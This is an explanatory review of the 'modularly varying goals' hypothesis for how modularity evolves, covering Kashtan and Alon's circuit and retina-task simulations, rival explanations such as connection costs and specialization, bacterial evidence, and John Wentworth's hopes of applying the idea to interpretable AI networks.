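# Modularly varying goals: does a modular environment produce modular networks?

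## What did Kashtan and Alon claim, and what did their experiments show?

Modularly varying goals (MVG) is a proposed explanation for why living things are often modular, meaning divided into parts that work more or less independently. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, introduced it in 2005 in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits and small neural networks. The networks that evolved under a fixed task were not modular, but when the task kept changing and always combined the same smaller tasks, the networks evolved a separate part for each smaller task. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, later hoped that a similar rule would predict when the neural networks inside AI systems split into parts that a person can study one at a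 time.

### The puzzle

A module is a group of network parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, and modularity is the degree to which a network divides into modules. Kashtan and Alon used the word in this network sense. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) note in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* that a geneticist may instead mean a set of genes that are active together, and an evolutionary biologist may mean a conserved sequence or structure. One can measure modularity in the network sense from a wiring diagram alone, but groups with separate connections (structural modularity) need not have separate functions (functional modularity).

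John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives several biological examples of modularity in *Evolution of Modularity*, a 2019 post based on a chapter of Alon's systems biology textbook. Protein subunits keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Bacteria follow a different chemical trail when biologists swap their receptor circuits. Manipulating particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, which would hardly be possible if the instructions for a leg were mixed in with the instructions for everything else.

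Simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modular designs. The standard tool is the genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random designs, each encoded by a "genome". It scores every design on a task, discards the poor ones, and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones. Some copies carry random changes (mutation), and some mix the genomes of two parents (recombination). The algorithm repeats this for thousands of rounds, or generations. The resulting designs often do the task well, but an engineer who examines one generally cannot tell which part does what.

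Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give two reasons why a search tends to end at non-modular solutions. These solutions vastly outnumber modular ones, so a blind search is far more likely to find them, and they usually score slightly better. A search that starts from a modular design does not stay modular for long, because so many mutations add a link between two modules that one of them almost always raises the score.

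Modular organisms adapt more easily because a change to one part leaves the others alone. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, explain why biologists have not found this sufficient to account for how modularity evolved. The benefit comes only over the long term, when circumstances change, while selection acts on how well organisms do now. Such indirect selection may be too weak to produce the amount of modularity found in nature.

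Other researchers had suggested before Kashtan and Alon's paper that environmental change favours modular designs. Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002), in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, reported from simple simulations that modularity arises spontaneously in response to variation, and that modular separation grows with the logarithm of the rate of variation. Their model was a grid of numbers that converted environmental conditions into an organism's traits. They used the share of zeros in the grid as a sign of modularity, since a zero means that a given condition has no effect on a given trait. Gardner and Zuidema (2003), in *Is evolvability involved in the origin of modular variation?*, objected that zeros were useful in this model because the target traits were close to zero, and grids with many zeros tend to produce such traits. When they reran the simulation with mutation switched off,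 so that no lineage could evolve, the share of zeros still rose to about 0.35, above the one third expected by chance. Their objection removes much of the early support for the idea that changing environments favour modularity, but does not refute it.

Kashtan and Alon claimed that changing goals produce modular networks only if the goals change in a certain way. Under modularly varying goals (MVG), the population faces a series of goals that combine the same subgoals in different ways. They compared this with a fixed goal, which stays the same throughout evolution.

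### Measuring modularity

To compare networks, Kashtan and Alon needed a number. They started from a measure called Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan had introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Q is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

L is the number of edges (connections) in the whole network. For each module, l is the number of edges with both ends inside it, and d is the sum of its nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. The sum is over all modules. As Fortunato (2007) explains in *Quality functions in community detection*, the first term is the fraction of edges that lie inside the module. The second is the fraction expected there if the edges were placed at random but every node kept its degree. A network with L edges has 2L edge-ends,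 of which d belong to the module, so the chance that both ends of a random edge land in the module is (d/2L) squared.

Two triangles joined by one edge form a network with 7 edges. Each triangle has 3 internal edges, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If each triangle counts as a module, then Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25), or about 0.36. Moving one of the two joined nodes into the other triangle's group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in a single group gives a Q of 0. The Q of a network is the highest value that any division of it reaches. With two modules the maximum is 0.5, a bound that McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) derive in *Modularity and random graphs*. The two triangles would reach it if the edge between them were removed.

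Random networks can score highly on Q because there are so many ways to divide a network that some division will look good by luck. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral give the example of 200 nodes where every pair has a 2 per cent chance of a connection. Such a network typically contains a division into seven groups with about 36 internal edges each, when a division drawn at random would give about 8. Their formula gives a Q of roughly 0.49, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan considered typical of networks with real community structure. McDiarmid and Skerman report that in large random networks Q shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the average degree, so a random network looks more modular when its nodes have fewer connections. Fortunato adds that the maximum of Q usually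 rises with network size, so raw values are a poor way to compare a small circuit with a large biological network.

Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled it. Their measure, Qm, places a network on a line between random networks (0) and the most modular ones attainable (1):

Qm = (Q − Q of random networks) / (highest attainable Q − Q of random networks)

If a network has a Q of 0.5, comparable random networks average 0.4 and the highest attainable Q is 0.7, then its Qm is (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.4), or about 0.33, well below the raw Q. Kashtan and Alon obtained a Qm of 0.54 for the transcription network of the bacterium *E. coli*, which shows which genes regulate which others. They also measured the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and a signalling network in human cells, to compare biological values with the simulated ones.

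### Logic circuits

The first experiments used circuits of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two binary inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1, and enough of these gates can compute any logical function. The circuits had four inputs (X, Y, Z and W) and one output, and a gate's output could feed back to an earlier gate. The fixed goal was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the MVG runs, the goal switched between this one and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W) every 20 generations.

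Both goals contain the same two XOR subgoals, but one combines them with AND and the other with OR. The two goals require different outputs on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, namely those where exactly one XOR is true. A circuit that is perfect for the AND goal therefore gets half its answers wrong when the goal changes to OR, which is no better than random guessing.

One might expect such treatment to slow evolution down. In fact all 50 MVG runs reached a perfect circuit, against 36 of the 50 fixed-goal runs, and they needed far fewer generations to do so. The MVG circuits were slightly larger, typically 11 gates to the fixed-goal circuits' 10. Their average Qm was 0.54, whereas the fixed-goal circuits averaged 0.12, not far above random. (That 0.54 is also the *E. coli* value is a curiosity; nothing in the experiment would lead one to expect the same figure.)

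The wiring diagrams support these numbers. Kashtan and colleagues describe the typical MVG circuit as three modules: one computes X XOR Y, another computes Z XOR W, and the last combines their outputs with AND or OR, depending on the current goal. Each cluster of gates has an identifiable function, so structural and functional modularity coincide here. When the goal switched, a few mutations to the wiring were enough to produce perfect circuits again within about five generations, about fifteen generations before the next switch.

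Despite the difference of one gate, modular circuits are not necessarily bigger. The standard way to build XOR takes four NAND gates, AND takes two and OR takes three, so a circuit with two separate XOR blocks needs 10 gates for the AND goal and 11 for the OR goal. The fixed goal therefore has a modular 10-gate solution, no larger than the tangled ones that evolved. Size alone cannot explain why the fixed-goal runs seldom ended with a modular circuit. The better explanation here seems to be the large number of tangled alternatives, the first of the two reasons that Kashtan and colleagues give.

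MVG gave a larger speedup on harder goals. In later simulations, Kashtan and colleagues measured the speedup as the median number of generations to a perfect solution under a fixed goal divided by the median under MVG. They report that this ratio rises roughly as the 0.7th power of the time the fixed goal takes. If one goal takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions, MVG should speed it up about five times as much. This pattern was fitted to logic circuits of modest size and can't safely be extrapolated very far, but it is evidence against the suspicion that MVG only helps with problems that were already easy.

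In one of two controls that bear on what causes the modularity, the goals still changed over time but shared no subgoals, and no modularity evolved. Kashtan and colleagues write that randomly varying goals usually lead to "evolutionary confusion" and rarely speed up evolution. This control separates Kashtan and Alon's claim from the broader one that Lipson and colleagues had made, because it shows that a population under constant disturbance does not become modular unless successive goals have something in common.

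In the other control, Kashtan and Alon switched modular circuits that had evolved under MVG to a fixed goal. The circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations, provided that there was a slight selection pressure for small size. Without that pressure, a circuit that already gives every answer correctly cannot improve its score by becoming less modular. With it, an 11-gate modular circuit can score slightly higher by losing a gate, and most of the ways to lose one disrupt the boundaries between modules. The control shows that modularity in these circuits lasts only as long as the goals keep varying, at least when selection favors small size. It also makes the fixed-goal result harder to attribute to unlucky starting conditions, because even populations that began with a modular solution lost it.

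### The retina task

Logic circuits with XOR goals are an extremely favorable setting for MVG, and Kashtan and Alon repeated the comparison on neural networks. Other groups have since reused their test problem, now generally known as the retina task. A small network receives an image four pixels wide and two high, each pixel black or white. Each half of the image has its own list of patterns that count as an "object", and the two lists differ slightly in Clune and colleagues' description. The network must report whether there is an object on both sides (the goal "L AND R") or on at least one side ("L OR R"). There are 256 possible images, so one can test a network on all of them.

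As in the circuits, the goals share subgoals. Detecting a left object and detecting a right object are the subgoals here, and AND or OR combines them. They are harder than XOR because each depends on four pixels instead of two inputs.

Each network had 15 neurons in four layers. Each neuron added up its weighted inputs and switched on if the total passed a threshold. A neuron could take at most three inputs, so the whole network could have at most 45 connections, and information from one side's four pixels had to pass through more than one layer before any neuron could depend on all four. The program kept the population of 600 networks in separate groups called islands. Every 10 generations, it copied the 50 best networks on each island to all the other islands, where they replaced networks that selection had eliminated.

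Neural networks that evolved under a fixed goal had an average Qm of 0.15. Under MVG, with the goal alternating between "L AND R" and "L OR R", the average was 0.35. MVG raised Qm in the circuits too, but the gap there was about twice as large (0.42, compared with 0.20 here). Networks with a Qm of 0.35 lean towards separate halves but still have a fair number of connections between them, so the case for MVG is weaker here than in the circuits. This is also the half of the paper that has been relied on most, because the neural networks are what later interested alignment researchers.

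The paper's title also mentions network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often in a network than expected by chance. Two motifs were common in the modular neural networks. In the bifan, two neurons both feed the same two others. In the diamond, one neuron feeds two others, which both feed a fourth. Some other patterns were rarer than in random networks. Biologists had already found motifs in biological networks, and Kashtan and Alon took their appearance under MVG as another similarity between the evolved networks and biological ones.

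### From circuits to organisms

The inference to biology is by analogy. An organism must do the same basic things to survive even as its surroundings change. In the summary of his doctoral thesis, Kashtan gives eating, moving and mating as examples of these functions, which are needed in different combinations under different conditions. A population that passes through many environments would then evolve a module for each recurring function and adapt to a new environment by rewiring the modules. The resulting design would adjust much more quickly but be somewhat worse than the best possible design for any one environment, just as the 11-gate circuits were slightly larger than necessary for AND. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the search ends up at modular networks because good solutions to the different goals lie close together in the modular region of the space of possible networks.

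In his post, Wentworth uses this to predict that an organism should have separate parts where requirements vary independently, but not where they hardly vary. He gives the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, as an example of the second case. Cells' requirements for it scarcely change, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Such examples are suggestive, but they are easy to choose after the fact.

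The same laboratory then ran a more systematic test. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, classified 117 bacterial species by how variable their natural habitats are and found that species from variable habitats have significantly more modular metabolic networks. This fits MVG, but also other explanations. According to *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, the causation could run the other way, with modular species better able to colonise varied habitats, and a study of Archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms, found no such relationship. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* reopened the question for bacteria as well. A habitat can also vary without varying modularly, and it was modular variation that mattered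 in the simulations. Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many biological environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough for the effect to matter.

In Kashtan and Alon's simulations, switching between goals with common subgoals was sufficient to produce modular structure in two kinds of small network evolved by a genetic algorithm, and the controls make it hard to attribute this to change alone. The simulations do not show that such switching is necessary, and Clune and colleagues later obtained modular networks under a fixed goal by penalizing connections. Results from networks of 11 gates or 15 neurons also don't show what happens with thousands or billions of parts, where there are far more non-modular solutions and modular ones may be far harder to find.

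Kashtan and Alon also knew the right decomposition in advance, because they had built it into the goals. The subgoals were clear in both the XOR and retina tasks, and every goal in a series used all of them. Natural environments and most of the tasks people train neural networks on don't come with a list of subgoals.

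## Why would changing goals favour modular networks, and what else could?

A circuit that evolved under MVG needs only a few generations to recover from a change of goal, and its wiring suggests why. Call the outputs of the two XOR modules p and q, and let three NAND gates combine them:

a = NAND(p, p), b = NAND(q, q), c = NAND(a, b)

A NAND gate that receives the same signal twice inverts it, so a is "not p" and b is "not q". Gate c outputs 0 only when a and b are both 1, which happens when p and q are both 0, so the circuit computes p OR q. Moving one input of a from p to q, and one input of b from q to p, changes the OR to an AND. Both gates then compute NAND(p, q), and c inverts this to give p AND q. This change moves only two connections and leaves the eight gates of the XOR modules unchanged.

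Selection can reward each move separately. Just after a switch from OR to AND, the old circuit is right on 8 of the 16 inputs. After the first move it outputs q, which is right on 12, and after the second it is right on all 16. Switching back to OR brings the same gains at each move. In a tangled circuit there may be no wire that carries p or q alone, so a change that corrects some outputs is likely to spoil others.

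This flexibility requires one extra gate. While the goal is AND, gates a and b do the same job, so a circuit without b that sent a's output to both inputs of c would work equally well. But that circuit would need a new gate when the goal changed back to OR. Lineages that keep the spare gate return to a perfect score sooner and so leave more descendants. This advantage is large when the goal changes every 20 generations, but would be much smaller if changes were rare.

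According to Lorenz and colleagues, the research group at the Weizmann Institute also proposed that changing goals help a population escape local optima, which are designs that no small change improves although better designs exist elsewhere. Under a fixed goal, a population can stay at a local optimum indefinitely. A new goal changes every design's score, so the population starts to move again. Any change of goal could do this, but when the goals share subgoals, progress on the new goal is also likely to be useful for the old one.

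### A model with an exact solution

Simulations of circuits are too complicated to solve on paper, so in 2009 Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuit with a matrix A, a square table of N × N numbers. It turns a list of N inputs, v, into a list of N outputs, u = Av. The inputs might be the amounts of different nutrients around a cell, and the outputs the activity of the genes that use them. Each number in A is the strength of one input's effect on one output. A goal consists of k input lists and the output that each should produce. With the inputs collected in a table V and the required outputs in a table U, the fitness of a matrix is:

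F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

F₀ is the highest possible benefit, and the double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The middle term is a penalty for interactions, and the last term is the error. Because ε is small, getting the outputs right matters much more than reducing interactions. A is modular if its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

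Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The first output is correct whenever the two numbers in the first row of A add up to 1, and infinitely many pairs do. The modular choice is (1, 0), which copies the first input and leaves out the second. But (½, ½) has a smaller penalty, because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1. The same holds for the second row, so the fittest matrix is non-modular.

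A second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first number in the row minus the second must then equal 1, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (½, −½), which is again non-modular. Each goal has infinitely many solutions, which form a line when plotted, and the two lines cross only at the modular solution, (1, 0). A population that alternates between the goals moves towards one line and then the other, and ends up near the crossing.

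Kashtan and colleagues assumed that A moves uphill in fitness at a speed proportional to the slope. Under a fixed goal, it quickly reaches the line of correct solutions, then moves slowly along it towards the fittest one, which takes a time proportional to 1/ε. When the goals alternate fast enough, no slow direction remains, so the time A takes to reach the modular solution hardly depends on ε. If ε is 0.01, A approaches the modular solution about a hundred times faster than it moves along the line under a fixed goal. The same reasoning works with more inputs and outputs if the goals together contain enough independent examples to determine a single matrix.

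Randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common. Their lines do not meet, and the population stays near a compromise that is poor for both. Occasionally they share a non-modular solution, and evolution then converges on it just as quickly. In this model, then, evolution is fast because the goals share a solution, and it produces modularity only when that solution is modular.

MVG favours a modular outcome even without a penalty on interactions, because the two lines still cross only at (1, 0) when ε is zero. The contrast with a fixed goal depends on the penalty, which makes the fixed-goal optimum non-modular and makes a modular matrix decay, over a time of about 1/ε, once the goals stop changing. Without the penalty, a population under a fixed goal would stay wherever it first reached the line.

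Kashtan and colleagues found similar results with other cost functions, but the form of the cost matters more than those results suggest. Squaring penalizes a few strong interactions more than many weak ones. If the cost were the number of non-zero entries, even a fixed goal would favour modularity, because the modular matrix in the example has two such entries and the non-modular one has four.

The model also matches the circuits only loosely, for two reasons. First, under a fixed goal the matrix gives correct outputs almost at once and then only reduces its fitness penalty, whereas in the circuit experiments MVG shortened the wait for a first perfect solution. Kashtan and colleagues reasonably compare the slow line to the plateaus on which harder searches stall, but this is only an analogy. Second, one matrix can satisfy both goals at once, while no circuit with a single output can compute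 both AND and OR at once. Combining both examples into one fixed goal would produce the same modular matrix, so changes over time are not essential in this model. A variant in which the goals have slightly different modular solutions is closer to the circuits, because the matrix becomes modular and then shifts a little at every switch.

### Connection costs

Clune and colleagues tested whether modularity could be a by-product of keeping connections few and short, an idea neuroscientists had suggested long before. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, with the fixed goal "L AND R". In 50 runs, they selected networks for performance alone. In another 50, they also selected for a low connection cost, the summed squared length of all connections, but only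 25 per cent of the time, so that performance remained more important. To test adaptation, they took networks that had reached a perfect score on one goal and switched them to the other.

| | With connection cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right pixels in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| Runs with one neuron solving each subproblem perfectly | 39% | 0% |
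| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 12 | 222.5 |

These are raw Q values, so they aren't comparable with Kashtan and Alon's Qm, and part of the gap may exist only because networks that evolved with the cost have fewer connections. Clune and colleagues also found higher modularity with a cost on a task with no separate subproblems, which was to report whether any four pixels are black. The second and third rows of the table are therefore better evidence than the first, because they show that the networks divided the task into left and right.

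The median network that evolved with the connection cost classified every image correctly, while the median without it got 98 per cent right. The cost still produced modular networks when the researchers shuffled the pixels' positions, so the result did not depend on the left pixels sitting next to each other. It also held when they based the cost on the number of connections instead of their length. Making mutations ten times more likely to delete a connection than to add one did not produce modular networks, so selection for low cost seems to be what mattered.

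Clune and colleagues also ran MVG, switching between "L AND R" and "L OR R" at different rates. At the most effective rate, MVG produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did under a fixed goal, but it produced significantly less when the goal changed too slowly. MVG and the connection cost together produced more modularity than either alone. In the paper, Clune and colleagues therefore treat modularity as the probable result of several forces. In their press materials, they go further and say that modularity evolves because it saves wiring, not because it speeds up adaptation. Their experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it has happened in nature. In later simulations, reported in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), connection costs also led to hierarchy, in which networks solve a problem by solving smaller problems within it.

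Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity across biology. In the comments on his 2019 post, he argued that if these costs were a binding constraint, organisms would spend a large share of their resources on connections. The human brain may do so, but most organisms probably don't, and bacteria need so few copies of their signalling molecules that making them takes few resources. He also argued that connection costs produce modularity only when they closely balance the benefits of connections, because otherwise one overwhelms the other. Since modularity is found at every level of nearly every organism, its cause should be more robust than that.

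Wentworth's point about resources is not decisive, because selection acts on differences between rivals. A small saving can therefore matter when many designs work equally well, as they do on the retina task. His point about balance is harder to answer. Clune and colleagues still got modular networks under a fixed goal when connection cost affected selection all of the time instead of a quarter of the time. But their algorithm avoids much of the balancing that Wentworth had in mind, because it keeps networks with a range of trade-offs between performance and cost in the population. It does not add the two into one score, whereas an organism's reproductive success is a single score.

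### Specialization

MVG also does little to explain modularity in traits that stay the same for millions of years, because under MVG modularity needs frequent changes of goal to survive. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives the example of the gene network that lays out the segments of a fruit fly's body. This network is a well-known module, and its genes do similar work in many segmented animals. It is hard to believe that continuing fluctuations in the demands on a fly's segments keep it separate.

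They propose that modularity arises when a body acquires specialized parts. The same genes must then produce a new pattern of activity in one place while still producing the old one elsewhere. To test this, they simulated networks of ten genes, each active or inactive, that could activate or repress one another. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one, depending on their starting state. The two patterns differed in the activity of five of the ten genes.

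Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the two sets of five genes tended to end up in different modules. A connection between a gene that must switch and a gene that must stay constant is harmful because a change in one disturbs the other, so selection removes such connections. When all ten genes had to switch, the populations still evolved to produce both patterns but did not become more modular. Where modularity arose, it lasted for at least 10,000 more generations under unchanged selection.

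In this account, as in MVG, modules reflect demands that partly overlap. But under MVG the network meets those demands at different times, so a circuit computes AND and its mutated descendants compute OR, while in a specialized body a single genotype must produce both patterns throughout. The matrix model is in this respect closer to specialization than to the circuits it was meant to explain, because one matrix ends up satisfying both goals. The direct evidence for specialization is still limited because it comes from very small simulated networks. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner note that a proper test would compare the gene networks of several related species.

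### Evidence from bacteria

Parter and colleagues found a correlation between habitat variability and network modularity in 117 bacterial species, which seemed to confirm MVG in real organisms. In the bacteria's metabolic networks, the nodes are chemical compounds and each connection is a reaction that turns one compound into another. They ranked the species in six classes by how variable their habitats are, from bacteria that cannot live without a host, whose surroundings hardly change, to bacteria that live in soil. This ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with Qm. However, bacteria from variable habitats also have larger networks, and a statistical control for size reduced the correlation to 0.24. Another control, which shrank every network to 60 compounds, left it at 0.59. The classes were very uneven in size, with 35 host-bound species and only three from soil.

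Their most instructive example compares two related species, *E. coli* and *Buchnera*. *E. coli* moves between the gut and the outside world, and its surroundings sometimes supply only one of histidine (an amino acid) and purines (components of DNA). It has separate pathways for making them. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it must always make histidine. Histidine production yields a compound that is also made in one step of the purine pathway. *Buchnera* has merged the two pathways and uses fewer enzymes, as MVG predicts for a lineage whose goals have stopped varying.

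The general correlation has not held up well. In *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013), Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the analysis on 115 of the species with an updated database of reactions and found essentially no correlation (−0.03). The same method gave a significant correlation of 0.31 with an older version of the database, so the method probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the links added in the update involved new compounds. The share that joined compounds already in the network was smallest in host-bound bacteria and larger in bacteria from variable habitats, which may have made the modules of bacteria from variable habitats less distinct. Takemoto concluded that the original finding was probably a product of incomplete data, but allowed that a better measure of habitat variability might still reveal an effect. Takemoto (2015), in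 *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, extended the negative result to flies and mammals.

In *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, Wanding Zhou and Luay Nakhleh did find the original trend in 806 microbes. But Qm, which is supposed to correct for network size, rose steeply with the number of enzymes in the network. When they compared only species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat made a significant difference in just 4 of 16 groups. One comparison favours an environmental effect, because bacteria that can live with or without oxygen had more modular networks than those that always need it, and the number of enzymes did not explain the difference. Takemoto's data show the same difference, but the two analyses conflict on whether bacteria that live without oxygen are more or less modular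 than those that need it. These results depend so much on the database and on how one draws the network that they give MVG little support.

Even a firm correlation would not distinguish MVG from other explanations. Bacteria turn genes on and off as conditions change, so one genotype has to cope with many environments. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that their account then predicts the same pattern. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, showed that having to cope with many environments can alone produce modularity. They sampled random networks of 831 reactions that could support life on up to 89 carbon sources, with no selection for fast adaptation. The more carbon sources a network had to handle, the more of its reactions belonged to modules, which they defined as sets of reactions whose rates always stay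 in proportion. Goodman and Feldman (2016), in *Stochastically varying environments promote evolution of modularity and hierarchy*, report that randomly varying environments also favour modularity in simulated bacterial metabolism, which fits both accounts.

### Which accounts compete?

Some of these causes can work together, as MVG and connection costs did in Clune and colleagues' simulations. The team suggests that connection costs could act first, because selection for adaptability cannot begin until a network is modular enough to adapt faster. Gene duplication could also supply that initial modularity, since copying part of a network makes the whole more modular. Lorenz and colleagues object that duplication does not explain why the modules persist when better non-modular designs exist, so one of the other causes would have to maintain them.

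The accounts differ in what they predict will happen to modules when conditions stop changing. MVG predicts that modules will decay. If connection costs maintain them, they should remain. If specialization maintains them, they should remain for as long as the organism needs all of its activity patterns. The fly's segments therefore count against MVG as a general explanation, but not against its role in traits that face changing demands. *Buchnera* fits MVG, but it also fits specialization, because the bacterium no longer has to make purines without making histidine.

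*Buchnera* fits the connection-cost account poorly, because there economy merged two modules instead of separating them. The simulations conflict in the same way. Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost their modularity under a fixed goal when selection favoured fewer gates, while Clune and colleagues' networks gained modularity when selection favoured fewer or shorter connections. Sharing a part between two functions reduces the number of parts but links the functions. Whether economy favours modules therefore depends on whether extra parts or extra connections reduce fitness more, and nobody has measured this for most biological networks.

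## What did Wentworth and his collaborators hope to build on the idea?

In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth concluded from Kashtan and Alon's experiments that, as a general rule, the modules of an evolved system come to match those of its environment. Bacteria that swim towards food have separate components for sensing, processing and movement, because different species face different combinations of demands on these components.

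In a later review of the post, Wentworth extended the rule to machine learning. Training selects among networks much as evolution selects among organisms, so he expected trained neural networks to have modular parts too, which people who know the environment would recognize. Alignment researchers might then find the part of an AI system that represents its goal and examine it directly.

### From the world to the network

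Wentworth's argument starts from the claim that parts of the world affect one another only through limited summaries. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he gives the example of a water bottle, which contains an astronomical number of particles, though six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it points. His post *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) uses the example of a gas in a box. Every collision amplifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time even the most intelligent observer can use only their total energy, their number and the size of the box for prediction.

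Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions consist of the small amount of information about each part of the world that still matters far away from it.

Even if all this is true, a network could use human concepts without having a separate part for each. In the interview, Wentworth treats the step from abstractions in the world to modules in the network as a claim that needs its own support. MVG mattered to him because it was experimental evidence that selection can copy the divisions of an environment into the structure of a network.

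A network can perform well without having any readable structure. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt the results, and still perform perfectly. He expects readable structure to come from two other properties of the designs that selection finds. They should be robust, so that they still work when the environment changes a little, and broad, so that they still work when their own parameters change a little. MVG is an example of selection for robustness. For breadth, he argues that a module often has many more parameters than signals it exchanges with other modules, so many changes inside it leave those signals unchanged.

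He also offered a mathematical argument that weak interactions between parameters make an optimum broad, but it seems to be backwards. Suppose that moving two parameters by x and y from their best values raises the error by ½(x² + y²) + cxy, where c is the strength of their interaction. The area in which the error stays below a given level is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²). It is smallest when the parameters do not interact, and about two thirds larger when c is 0.8. After a commenter questioned the argument, Wentworth conceded that he had plausibly made a sign error. His informal argument about signals does not depend on this calculation, but it is also unproven.

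Wentworth wanted a selection theorem, a result stating which internal structures a selection or training process will favour across many environments. In *Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents* (2021), he hoped that better theorems of this kind would become a foundation for understanding human values and the goals that arise inside AI systems. He considered modularity particularly promising because there were experiments but, as far as he knew, no general theorem. A theorem about modules might lead to others about whether agents have separate parts for their goals, their models of the world and their search for plans.

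In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes up Wentworth's programme and proves a result about "informational modularity". An agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and these bets fall into blocks. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the best bets after them are opposite, and each would win at least 75 per cent of the time. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet badly after at least one of them, so an agent that performs well on average must distinguish such histories in every block. For example, if the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 1 per cent on average, and a block makes up half of all bets, its memory can confuse such histories in at most 6 per cent of draws from that block.

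Nayebi's theorem limits which histories an agent's memory can fail to distinguish, but not how that memory is organized. An agent could store every distinction in a single encrypted representation and satisfy the theorem as well as an agent with a separate part for each block. The theorem therefore does not show that abstractions in the world lead to modules in the network.

### Defining a modular change

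Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a researcher posting as Avery tried to fill that gap in 2022. They began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on alignment problems, with Wentworth as their mentor. McDougall (2022) introduces the project's posts in *Selection Theorems: Modularity*. The project later continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team wrote the first posts after about ten weeks of part-time work and described their ideas as early and exploratory.

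Kashtan and Alon had given examples of modularly varying goals without a formal definition, so the team wrote one. Let L₁ and L₂ be loss functions that measure a network's error on two goals. The change from L₁ to L₂ is modular if some network that minimizes L₁ and some network that minimizes L₂ have the same parameters outside a single module.

Kashtan and Alon's circuits pass this test. One circuit computes the AND goal perfectly, another computes the OR goal perfectly, and they differ only in the wiring of the three gates that combine the XOR modules. But almost any other pair of goals may pass too. A commenter noted that a network can often perform its task with about 10 per cent of its parameters. One could then call those parameters a module, rewrite them completely for the new goal and leave the idle 90 per cent alone. The team had assumed networks much larger than their tasks require,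 so idle parameters would be common. They accepted the objection. A better definition would have to require that the unchanged part contributes to the output, which means measuring how much each part contributes.

The definition also uses the word "module", so it is only as good as one's definition of a modular network. It concerns only which networks exist, and a modular solution can exist without evolution or training ever finding it.

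### Fewer parameters to search

To explain why selection would find the modular solution, the team compared how much of a network must change when the goal does. Almost every parameter in a tangled network may need a new value, while a perfectly modular network needs new values only for the parameters of one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

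How much time this saves depends on the search method. A blind search over 100 on-off parameters has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try, but only 1,024 if 90 of the parameters can stay fixed. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error, gains much less. The team guessed that, close to an optimum, gradient descent's running time scales somewhere between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. A module with a tenth of the parameters would then adapt about three to ten times faster.

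Even this saving assumes that the search leaves the other modules unchanged. Bushnaq pointed out in the comments that training measures only the loss of the whole network, so if one module works well and another badly, it may make the good one worse. But he thought that size might favor modularity. The more parameters a network has, the harder it is to coordinate all their interactions, until the only workable solutions may be those in which most interactions are zero. Large networks would then be modular and tiny ones would not, the opposite of what we would expect if modular solutions became harder to find as networks grew.

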